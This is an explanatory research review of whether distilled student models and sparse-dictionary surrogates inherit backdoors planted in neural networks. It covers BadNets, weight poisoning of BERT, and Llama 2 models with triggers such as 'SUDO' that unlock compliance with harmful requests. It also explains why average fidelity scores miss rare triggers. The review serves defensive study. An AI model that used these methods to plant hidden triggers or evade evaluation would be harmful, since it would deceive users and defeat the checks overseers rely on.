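# Do distilled and interpretable surrogates of a neural network capture planted trigger behaviours?

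## What are planted triggers and surrogate models, and why test one with the other?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A surrogate is a model fitted to imitate another network and then used or studied in its place. In distillation, engineers train a surrogate, called the student, to match the outputs of the original network, called the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and needs less computation to run. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes internally, build another kind of surrogate by fitting a sparse dictionary model to the network's activations (the vectors of numbers that pass between its layers), because the dictionary's entries are easier to interpret than the network's neurons.

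Both methods minimise an average error over a large sample of inputs, so rare inputs have little effect on the result. A backdoor is close to the worst case because it drastically changes the network's behaviour on inputs that an ordinary sample almost never contains. This makes it a useful test of what a surrogate leaves out.

### Backdoors in images and text

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took a classifier of handwritten digits, copied some of its training images, brightened one or more pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels, so that a marked 4 was labelled as a 5, a marked 5 as a 6, and so on. After they retrained the network on the original images and the marked copies, it gave the false label to more than 99% of marked test images. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against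 0.50% for a network trained without the marked copies, so a buyer who tested it on held-out clean images would find nothing wrong. The same method worked on a traffic-sign detector, which labelled about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

In text, the trigger is often a single odd word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in the language model BERT that survived later training on a sentiment task. The classifier gave a test sentence calling a film lifeless a 0.10% probability of being positive, but 100% when the meaningless string "cf" was inserted. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the behaviour on unrelated text, where someone would notice. Ordinary training on sentences with that word would also tend to overwrite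 the backdoor.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, define them for language models, and the definitions carry over to classifiers:

- Attack success rate: the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.
- False trigger rate: the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears.

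An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative reviews and fed them to a clean classifier, which labelled 4.2% of them positive through ordinary error, so a 4% rate in a suspect model would not be evidence of a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues examined versions of the language model Llama 2 with planted backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. One had an attack success rate of 93.3%, but it also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests that carried no trigger, compared with about 1% for the unmodified model. Another had a success rate of only 23.3%, but its backdoor was much better hidden because it complied with only 2.7% of requests without the trigger.

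### Distillation

The modern form of the method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for each class $j$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. In distillation, the student is trained to match this whole distribution, which holds far more information than a single label. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. For one, the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million to the label 3 and one in a billion to the label 7, and for the other these probabilities may be swapped. They show which 2s look like which other digits, but they are too small to affect training much. Raising $\tau$ for both teacher and student makes them larger.

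Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the transfer data, the inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher, and let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the output distributions of teacher and student. The distillation loss is the average

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows large when an outcome has a high probability under the teacher but a low one under the student. For language models, the same loss compares distributions over the next token (a word or piece of a word). Users who cannot obtain the teacher's probabilities train the student on text sampled from the teacher instead.

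If a pattern occurs in a fraction $q$ of the transfer inputs, the student's errors on that pattern enter the loss with weight $q$. If $q$ is zero, the loss puts no direct constraint on what the student does with the pattern, but the student may still handle it correctly. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from their transfer data, and the student misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised one parameter, the student's bias for that class, it misread 14. But a 3 shares strokes with other digits, and the teacher's probabilities on those digits carry information about 3s. It is much less obvious whether clean data carry comparable information about a trigger such as a bright pixel in a corner or the string "cf".

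### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-describes a network's activations in terms of a much larger set of directions, of which only a few are in use at any moment. In the notation of Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, an encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to non-negative numbers $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

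$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $h_j$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the squared length of this error, averaged over activations from a large body of text, and keeps most of the $h_j$ at zero through a penalty or a hard cap on the number that are nonzero. Researchers test whether a feature matters by setting its $h_j$ to zero (ablation) or by adding its direction to the activations (steering).

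An SAE reconstructs an activation from that same activation, so it describes a state of the network but not how the network reached it. A transcoder instead predicts the output of an MLP, the feed-forward block that alternates with attention in a transformer, from the MLP's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wanted to trace how features give rise to one another. MLPs made this difficult because a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so they approximated the MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active.

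Once a transcoder predicts a layer's output, it can take the layer's place. A replacement model is the original network with some of its layers or activations swapped for their sparse dictionary versions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well as their own layer's. Their largest version was still far from interchangeable with the original, giving the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since it used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

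To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which freezes the attention patterns and adds the missing reconstruction error back in as a fixed term. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only on the input used to compute the error, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen and colleagues also caution that matching outputs do not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

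### Fidelity scores

The simplest measure of how closely a student matches its teacher is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which both rank the same answer first. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports it together with the average KL divergence, which compares the two models' full output distributions. The paper keeps both measures separate from accuracy, because even unrelated models agree whenever both are right. Two models with test accuracies of 75% and 95%, for example, must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70% of inputs. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student from an independent teacher and check whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often.

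High agreement is hard to reach. In their tests, a small digit classifier distilled into a copy of its own architecture passed 99% agreement, given enough transfer data. ResNet-56, an image network trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, fell far short of that, even though its student had the same architecture and so could in principle have matched it perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found agreement below 100% in every setting it tested.

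SAEs have two usual scores. Variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\mu$; *Aligned Training* (2026) computes it over $K$ activations as

$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x_k - \mu\|^2}.$$

This treats all variation alike, whether or not the network's behaviour depends on it. Loss recovered looks at behaviour. The procedure in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical. The experimenter runs the language model over the same text three times: unmodified, with the activations at one layer set to zero, and with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Each run yields an average cross-entropy (CE), which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of the text. Then

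$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

Scores near the top of this scale are common, and they make an SAE look more faithful than it is. An SAE with 16 million features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recovered 98.2%. Suppose the unmodified model has a loss of 3 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) and zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10. Recovering 98.2% of the gap leaves the loss about 0.13 nats too high, enough to make the language model noticeably worse. The same paper's preferred measure is how much less training compute would produce a model with the degraded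 loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, calls a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient".

Loss recovered has another problem with backdoors, because it compares predictions with the text, and the text may not contain the planted behaviour. If the trigger occurs in ordinary prose and ordinary prose follows it, a reconstruction that has lost the backdoor predicts the next words better than the original network does, so its score rises. The KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the patched model's outputs does not have this problem.

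### One trigger in a million

Suppose that a trigger occurs in one input per million, and that a surrogate matches the original network everywhere except on those inputs, where it always fails. Top-1 agreement is then 99.9999%. An evaluator who draws 10,000 random test inputs has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%, of drawing even one that contains the trigger. In the other 99% of cases the measured agreement is a perfect 100%. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger once, the evaluator needs about three million inputs.

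Scores that weigh the size of an error do little better. If the teacher gives the planted output a probability close to 1 and the student gives it one in ten thousand, the KL divergence on that input is about 9.2 nats, which is a huge disagreement. Averaged over a million inputs, it adds only 0.0000092 nats. The 0.13 nats in the SAE illustration above is about 14,000 times larger, so the effect of a total failure on the trigger would be too small to notice among the dictionary's ordinary errors. The test text is also usually short. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. A trigger occurring once per million tokens would have roughly a 12% chance of appearing in them at least once.

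A trigger may be even rarer in clean data than one in a million. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of their clean digit images was always dark before they put the trigger there, so the trigger never appeared in clean data and no number of clean test images would have revealed it.

Planting the trigger removes the sampling problem. Because the experimenter knows the pattern, they can insert it into as many inputs as the test requires and measure the attack success rate of the original network and the surrogate on the same inputs. De Muri and colleagues used 300 harmful requests, enough to estimate a success rate with a standard error of less than three percentage points. If the trigger appeared in one of every million inputs, random sampling would need 300 million inputs on average to supply as many cases.

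Some planted behaviours can also be recognised by a program, without human judgement. Antoun and colleagues work with Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted triggers that switch the language of the output. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English prompt in French, and a language-identification program counts how often this happens. The behaviour is harmless, and the count can be repeated for any surrogate. Before crediting a feature's ablation with suppressing the switch, Antoun and colleagues insert the complete SAE reconstruction, with no feature removed, and require that the model still change language at least half the time. Without this check, they could mistake an SAE that failed to reconstruct the backdoor for one that had found it.

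## Does a student trained on clean data inherit the teacher's backdoor?

A student trained on clean data usually does not inherit the teacher's backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the transfer data, the student can reach the lowest possible loss with or without the backdoor, so its behaviour on the trigger depends on its initial weights and on how it generalises from clean inputs.

### What the loss leaves open

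In a classifier with a single layer, the argument is exact. Suppose the student computes the logit for class $j$ as $w_j \cdot x$, where $x$ lists the brightness of each pixel. At temperature 1, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_S(j\mid x_i) - p_T(j\mid x_i)\big)\,x_i .$$

Every term in the sum is a multiple of a transfer image. In the digit images that Gu and colleagues used, the bottom right corner was always dark, so the entry for a corner pixel is zero in every clean $x_i$. Training therefore never changes the weight on that pixel. If that weight started close to zero, the trigger has almost no effect on the student, but if the student started as a copy of the teacher, it keeps the teacher's large weight and the whole backdoor.

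The result for the copied student holds for any architecture. A copy matches the teacher on every input, so its distillation loss and gradient are zero from the first step, and training leaves it unchanged.

A convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, so training on clean images also changes its response to a bright corner. But no term in the loss pulls that response towards the teacher's. Similarly, in a language model, the input vector for a word that never occurs in the transfer text receives no gradient, unless the model also uses that vector to predict words.

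Clean inputs can still carry information about the trigger if they partly activate the backdoor, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from other digits. A photograph with faint noise might resemble an image trigger, and a sentence might contain one word of a longer trigger phrase. Attackers can exploit this overlap by combining common words into a trigger. Traits can also pass through apparently unrelated outputs when teacher and student share a base model. Neither route obviously applies to a rare string, so the simple prediction is that a student trained on clean data will not inherit the backdoor.

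### Distillation as a defence for image classifiers

Researchers have used this gap in the loss to try to clean suspect image classifiers. *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by Using Knowledge Distillation* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) proposed distillation as a way to disable a backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on labelled clean images and uses that copy as the teacher. The defender then trains the original network, as the student, to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image a layer responds most strongly.

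NAD's student therefore starts with the whole backdoor, and loses it only if the fine-tuned teacher differs enough from the student to remove it. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested NAD against six kinds of backdoor on two datasets. NAD reduced the mean attack success rate from 97.2% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 97.5% to 31.8% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The results varied widely between attacks. After NAD, one attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 53% of the time, and one on GTSRB, which overlays a wave pattern on the image, succeeded 97% of the time. Fine-tuning alone had left both at about 97%.

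Pang and colleagues' own method needs no labels, and it deals with the starting weights directly. They copy the backdoored network and replace about 20% of its weights with random values, from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last convolutional blocks. Then they train this damaged copy to match the original's output probabilities on 2,500 clean images. Averaged over 14 backdoored models for each kind of attack, the results were:

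| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 3.7% | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| GTSRB | 97.5% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 97.1% |

They also tried spreading the random weights evenly through the network and concentrating them in the early layers. Both brought mean attack success on CIFAR-10 below 4%, although the second cut clean accuracy to 86%. Since all three versions randomised about the same share of the weights, the comparison does not show how little randomisation would be enough. With none, the student would start at zero loss, so training would not change it.

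They also trained some students on only the teacher's top label for each clean image, which discards the small probabilities that Hinton and colleagues valued. Mean attack success was 2.8% for these students, against 3.7% for those trained on the full probabilities. Most of the difference came from WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. For the other five attacks, the full probabilities seem to have carried little or no information about the trigger.

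The defence was less reliable when the transfer images came from outside the classifier's own classes. When Pang and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 models with photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a backdoor triggered by faint random noise still succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 5% when they used CIFAR-10 images. With traffic signs as transfer data, WaNet's warping trigger succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 10%. They suggest that some web photographs contain light noise similar to the triggers, so the teacher would show traces of its backdoor on them. This explanation fits their finding that, for the three attacks with faint triggers spread over the whole image, attack success rose as they added more of the outside photographs. If the student had merely failed to overwrite the weights it copied, more training images should have reduced it.

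A student with a low attack success rate can also still have a weakened backdoor. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied NAD to a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a 3 by 3 pixel patch, and the success rate fell from 100% to 7%. It rose to 84% when the same patch was placed in all four corners of each image, and to 100% with nine patches. Nine patches cover about 8% of the image, which seems too little to send every image to the attacker's chosen class unless some of the backdoor remained. With a 2 by 2 pixel patch, the remaining backdoor was much weaker, and nine copies succeeded only 13% of the time. NAD is a hard case because its student starts with the backdoor, but repeating the trigger would be a worthwhile test for any student that looks clean.

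### Six backdoored language models

In their language-model experiment, De Muri and colleagues instead started each student as a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, so the question is whether distillation can install a backdoor. The teachers were six Llama 2 models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, including the two described earlier. The researchers trained each student to match its teacher's full output distribution on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model complied with.

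| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | any of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | all three of these together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
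| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No student complied with more than 5.7% of triggered requests. For three of the six students, the trigger made no difference or slightly lowered the rate. The largest gap between the two student columns is three percentage points, for VPI (15 requests against 6). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance once in six comparisons.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of the triggers, whose words appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Even those instructions are usually ordinary, so a teacher that has learned to comply with harmful requests answers them normally.

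Some of the six rows are stronger evidence than others. The MTBA teacher complied with 10.3% of triggered requests and 5.0% of the others, so it had hardly any backdoor for the student to inherit. The RLHF-p teacher is the best test because the trigger raised its compliance by 80 percentage points. Almost none of that increase reached the student.

Benchmark scores in the same paper make it unlikely that the student lacks the backdoor because it learned very little from its teacher. The RLHF-p teacher scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its student started as the clean Llama 2 model, which scored 46%, and also dropped to 38%. The students of the other five teachers stayed at 45% or 46%, so training on Alpaca alone did not cause the drop. Distillation therefore passed on this teacher's weakness on ordinary questions but not its backdoor.

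The absence of triggers in Alpaca may be only part of the reason the students did not inherit the backdoor. Alpaca is a set of general instructions with few harmful requests of any kind, so training on it may have left the students' original refusals intact. That would also explain why the RLHF-p student did not inherit its teacher's tendency to comply with harmful requests without the trigger, which fell from 12.7% to 1.3%.

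### Removing only the trigger

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations. Its planted behaviour makes the model refuse an ordinary instruction with a fixed sentence when the instruction contains the string "tq". The transfer prompts and the test prompts come from the same collection of everyday instructions. In the clean-data condition, none of the 3,000 transfer prompts contains "tq", so they differ from the triggered test prompts only in lacking the trigger.

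They planted this backdoor in teachers from three model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. During training, the trigger appeared at a random place in the instruction for half of the teachers and at the end for the other half. The students were smaller models from the same families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Each student learned from both the teacher's written answers and its next-token probabilities.

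To find out whether a model responds to "tq" in particular or to any odd string, Sumit and colleagues also test six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv". Let $A$ be the rate of refusals with the exact trigger and $C_1, \dots, C_6$ the rates with the control strings. Selectivity is then

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j .$$

Students did not inherit the backdoor when the transfer data contained no triggered prompts. The teachers refused on average at least 96% of prompts with the exact trigger, while the students refused at most 2.4%. The students' selectivity was also within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both positions of the trigger. Selectivity alone would not rule out inheritance, because Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end refused on 99% of the control strings too, and so had a selectivity of only 0.005 themselves.

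That highest figure comes from Qwen students whose teachers had learned the trigger at random positions. These students also refused 2.8% of prompts with control strings and 1.5% of prompts with no added string. Their teachers gave the fixed refusal on about 2% of unmodified instructions, so the transfer data probably contained a few of these refusals, from which the students could have learned a slight general tendency to refuse. Students of the same sizes learned to refuse at least 95% of triggered prompts, on average, when 150 of the 3,000 transfer prompts ended in "tq", so limited capacity does not explain the missing backdoor.

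The evidence covers one trigger string and one refusal sentence, in fairly small models. Within those limits, it is cleaner than the evidence from the Llama 2 experiment. It is also consistent with the argument from the loss that students do not acquire the response to a rare trigger if they start without the backdoor and never see the trigger.

### When a generator supplies the transfer images

Sometimes the person distilling a model has no suitable data at all. Data-free distillation gets round this by producing artificial inputs during training. In the adversarial version that Yan and colleagues examine, a second network $G$, the generator, turns random vectors $z$ into images. Let $T$ and $S$ stand for the logits of teacher and student. The training measures their disagreement as

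$$D = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|T(G(z)) - S(G(z))\|_1\big].$$

The generator's updates increase $D$ and the student's updates reduce it. Each time the student learns to match the teacher on one kind of image, the generator shifts to images where they still differ. The aim is for the student and teacher to agree over the entire input space, including on images unlike any in a normal dataset.

Adversarial distillation can pass on a backdoor because it searches for images on which the student and teacher disagree, and a clean student and a backdoored teacher disagree strongly on triggered images. Yan and colleagues tried plain adversarial distillation on classifiers with many different patch triggers. The students' attack success rate averaged about 50% and reached 98% for some triggers. Distillation on images reconstructed from the teacher gave similar results. The variation between triggers suggests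 that the generator produces some trigger patterns but not others.

The starting weights could be a confounding factor. DHBE, the defence the paper proposes, starts its student as a copy of the backdoored teacher. If the plain runs did the same, the surviving backdoors might come more from the copied weights than from the generated images. One DHBE experiment provides some evidence against this, because a copied starting point did not preserve the backdoor. Yan and colleagues switched off the term that suppresses backdoors, and attack success still fell from 100% to 8.9%. They attribute the fall to the artificial patches that continued to pass through the student and changed the statistics its normalisation layers use.

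DHBE uses a suppression term to keep the student from inheriting the backdoor, deliberately making it less faithful to the teacher. Another generator produces small patches, and training penalises the student whenever adding a patch changes its output. Averaged over nine combinations of attack and patch size on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 87.3% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.3%.

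The results for data-free distillation are therefore consistent with the argument from the loss. The student's owner may never have handled a triggered image, but the generator can produce something close to one, and the loss then trains the student to match the teacher on it. Distillation on a fixed set of clean images protects the student partly because that set is limited.

### Students that match the teacher's hidden features

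Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* that student image classifiers with architectures similar to their teacher's kept most of its backdoor. They distilled a Wide ResNet teacher trained on CIFAR-100 into two smaller Wide ResNets. After distillation, one attack succeeded on 94% to 96% of triggered images, and another on 75% to 80%.

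Chen and colleagues say that their defence, RobustKD, uses clean images, but they do not say which images they used for the baseline, ordinary distillation. If the baseline also used clean images, as seems likely, its students acquired a backdoor from data without the trigger.

The two attacks still succeeded 94% and 73% of the time when the same teacher trained a ResNet-56, which has a different architecture, so similarity between student and teacher does not explain their success. The paper gives two sets of results for one pairing of teacher and student, and they differ by about six percentage points for each attack, so the small differences in success rate between architectures mean little.

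Two other features of the experiment matter more, and the first is the kind of distillation. These students learned to match both the teacher's outputs, as in the formula for $L$, and its activations at several hidden layers. Even when a backdoored network gives normal answers to clean images, its hidden activations can differ from those of a clean network, and matching them passes the difference to the student. Chen and colleagues found that the variance of hidden features was typically at least 30% higher in backdoored models than in normal ones. When they reduced this variance during distillation, attack success fell to between 1% and 13% in the students built like their teacher.

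Unlike the usual attacks, these two were also designed to survive the transfer from one model to another. One, called CKD, forces chosen neurons in the teacher towards a fixed value whenever the trigger appears. The other ties the trigger to features in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues initially also tested a third attack, which was not designed to survive transfer. After the same feature distillation, it succeeded on only 21% to 24% of triggered CIFAR-100 images.

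That is far below the other two, but not zero. With 100 classes, a clean network would rarely pick the attacker's class by accident, so some of the ordinary backdoor may have transferred to the student as well. Without the teacher's own success rate for this attack, it is hard to tell how much was lost. The clean results for language models came from students that matched only their teachers' outputs, so they may not apply to students that also copy hidden activations.

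## If the student sees some triggered inputs, does it learn the same backdoor?

The student usually learns the planted response, but often gives it on different inputs than its teacher does. In some model families, the student learns almost as much from a few poisoned examples as from a backdoored teacher.

### A lost backdoor and a broader one

The most detailed evidence comes from Sumit and colleagues, whose students did not inherit the backdoor when the transfer prompts lacked the trigger. In their main condition, 150 of the 3,000 transfer prompts (5%) contained the trigger "tq", and the teacher answered nearly all of these with its fixed refusal. They planted the backdoor three times for each combination of model family and trigger position, giving 18 teacher-student pairs. They tested every model on 120 new instructions, each in eight versions: one with "tq", six with a control string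 and one unchanged. They sampled eight answers per version, so each model's refusal rate on the exact trigger is based on 960 answers.

The Qwen teachers that learned the trigger at random positions refused on 96% of prompts with "tq" and on 51% of prompts with a control string. Their students refused on 16% and 19%. The selectivities are

$$S_{\text{teacher}} = 0.96 - 0.51 = 0.45, \qquad S_{\text{student}} = 0.16 - 0.19 = -0.03.$$

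These students had no backdoor tied to "tq". They also refused 12% of the unmodified instructions, so most of their refusals on triggered prompts reflect a general tendency to refuse.

The table gives the average refusal rates, in per cent, and selectivities for all the families.

| Family | Trigger position | Teacher, "tq" | Teacher, controls | Student, "tq" | Student, controls | Teacher $S$ | Student $S$ |
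|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 0.450 | −0.026 |
| Llama | random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 0.612 | 0.190 |
| Gemma | random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 0.858 | 0.537 |
| Qwen | end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 0.005 | 0.513 |
| Llama | end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 0.294 | 0.910 |
| Gemma | end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 0.866 | 0.805 |

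With random positions, Gemma's selectivity fell by 0.32, but for a different reason from Qwen's. The Gemma students still refused on 79% of triggered prompts, so most of the backdoor had transferred. It had also become broader, with refusals on the control strings rising from 14% to 26%. About two thirds of the fall in selectivity comes from the weaker response to "tq" and one third from the extra refusals on the control strings. A failed transfer would also lower selectivity, so selectivity needs to be read alongside the two refusal rates.

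Distillation can also narrow a backdoor. The Qwen teachers that learned the trigger "tq" at the end of the instruction refused on almost any unusual pair of letters there. Their students refused on "tq" nearly as often as the teachers did, but on the control strings less than half as often. The Llama students became narrower still. Gemma's teachers were already selective, and their students changed little.

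With a longer trigger, by contrast, the students learned a less specific backdoor than their teachers had. Sumit and colleagues planted the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate" in Qwen teachers and used other polite sentences as controls. The teachers refused about 83% of prompts that ended with a control sentence about outside circumstances, such as the weather on a trip, but only 7% of those that ended with a request about the reply, such as to keep it concise. The students refused about 27% of prompts that ended with a request about the reply. They still refused 96% of prompts with the exact trigger, so the attack success rate alone would not have shown that they also refused many ordinary requests.

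### What the student needs from the teacher

The 150 triggered prompts are paired with refusals, so a student might learn the backdoor from these examples whatever else the teacher does. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher on the same 3,000 prompts, using the fixed refusal for the triggered prompts and human-written answers for the other 2,850. In two conditions, they also trained students on the teacher's written answers without its next-token probabilities. The table shows the students' selectivity.

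| Family | Trigger position | Full distillation | Teacher's text only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | −0.026 | – | −0.012 |
| Llama | random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | random | 0.537 | – | 0.098 |
| Qwen | end | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama | end | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma | end | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |

When the trigger is at the end, the teacher contributes almost nothing for Llama and Gemma. The three Llama teachers had selectivities of 0.61, 0.09 and 0.19, but their students all reached 0.91. If the students had copied their teachers' responses to other strings, their selectivities should have differed too. They seem instead to have learned from the examples which strings call for a refusal.

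The backdoored teacher still matters in practice because it generated the 150 refusals used in the distillation runs. A clean teacher would have answered those prompts normally. But for Llama and Gemma with the trigger at the end, an attacker who can put 150 poisoned answers into the training data gets nearly the same result without modifying the teacher.

Qwen's student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, did need the teacher. It refused about 10% of triggered prompts without the teacher, 62% with the teacher's text, and 95% with the teacher's probabilities as well. The no-teacher and text-only students were trained on the same refusals for triggered prompts, so the text-only student's extra 52 percentage points must come from the 2,850 ordinary answers, which have nothing to do with the trigger.

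Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds text from a larger model of its own family easier to fit than human writing, which leaves more of its capacity for the unusual examples. The average training loss was lower on the teachers' text (0.6 to 1.0) than on the human answers (1.9 to 2.1). The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style and training the student again.

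Training on text transfers the backdoor here only because some of the text contains the planted refusal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger made of common words and included no triggered prompts in the transfer data. Its text-only students refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, while some students that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions refused up to 85.5%.

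### Where in the prompt the trigger works

Sumit and colleagues also tested the trigger in positions not seen in training. The three Gemma teachers had been trained with "tq" only at the end of an instruction, but they still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, compared with 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Students trained without a teacher had similar refusal rates, 11% to 12% with the trigger in the middle and 77% to 79% with it at the end.

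The distillation loss helps to explain this. No transfer prompt had "tq" in the middle, so training never compared student and teacher on such a prompt. The student therefore had no examples of the teacher's broader backdoor, just as it has no examples of the backdoor at all when the transfer data contain no triggers.

The loss does not explain why the Gemma teachers responded to a trigger in the middle of the instruction, even though they too had seen it only at the end. They were larger than their students, and Sumit and colleagues trained them with a different method and a higher learning rate. But Qwen and Llama teachers trained the same way hardly responded to a trigger in the middle, so the cause remains unknown.

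Random placement seems to make the backdoor harder for a student to learn. A trigger at the end always has the same surroundings, whereas one at a random position appears in up to 150 different contexts. This could explain the low selectivity of the students trained on random positions without a teacher, though the experiments do not isolate it as the cause. The Llama students from this condition refused on 46% of prompts with "tq" in the middle and 76% with it at the end, while their teachers refused on almost all of both.

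### From 60 triggered prompts to 300

For Qwen, Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts while keeping the total at 3,000. The refusal rates are again percentages.

| Trigger position | Triggered prompts | Student, "tq" | Student, controls | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end | 60 (2%) | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.008 |
| end | 150 (5%) | 95.0 | 43.7 | 0.513 |
| end | 300 (10%) | 97.9 | 44.4 | 0.535 |
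| random | 60 (2%) | 7.2 | 7.9 | −0.007 |
| random | 150 (5%) | 16.1 | 18.6 | −0.026 |
| random | 300 (10%) | 34.9 | 34.3 | 0.006 |

With the trigger at the end, the backdoor appeared between 60 and 150 prompts. Doubling the number again did not make the student better at telling "tq" from other strings, presumably because none of the extra examples paired a wrong string with a normal answer.

In the random-position rows, attack success rises fivefold, but refusals on the control strings rise just as fast. At the highest dose, the students also refused 20% of unmodified instructions. Anyone who measured only attack success would mistake this pattern for a gradually learned backdoor.

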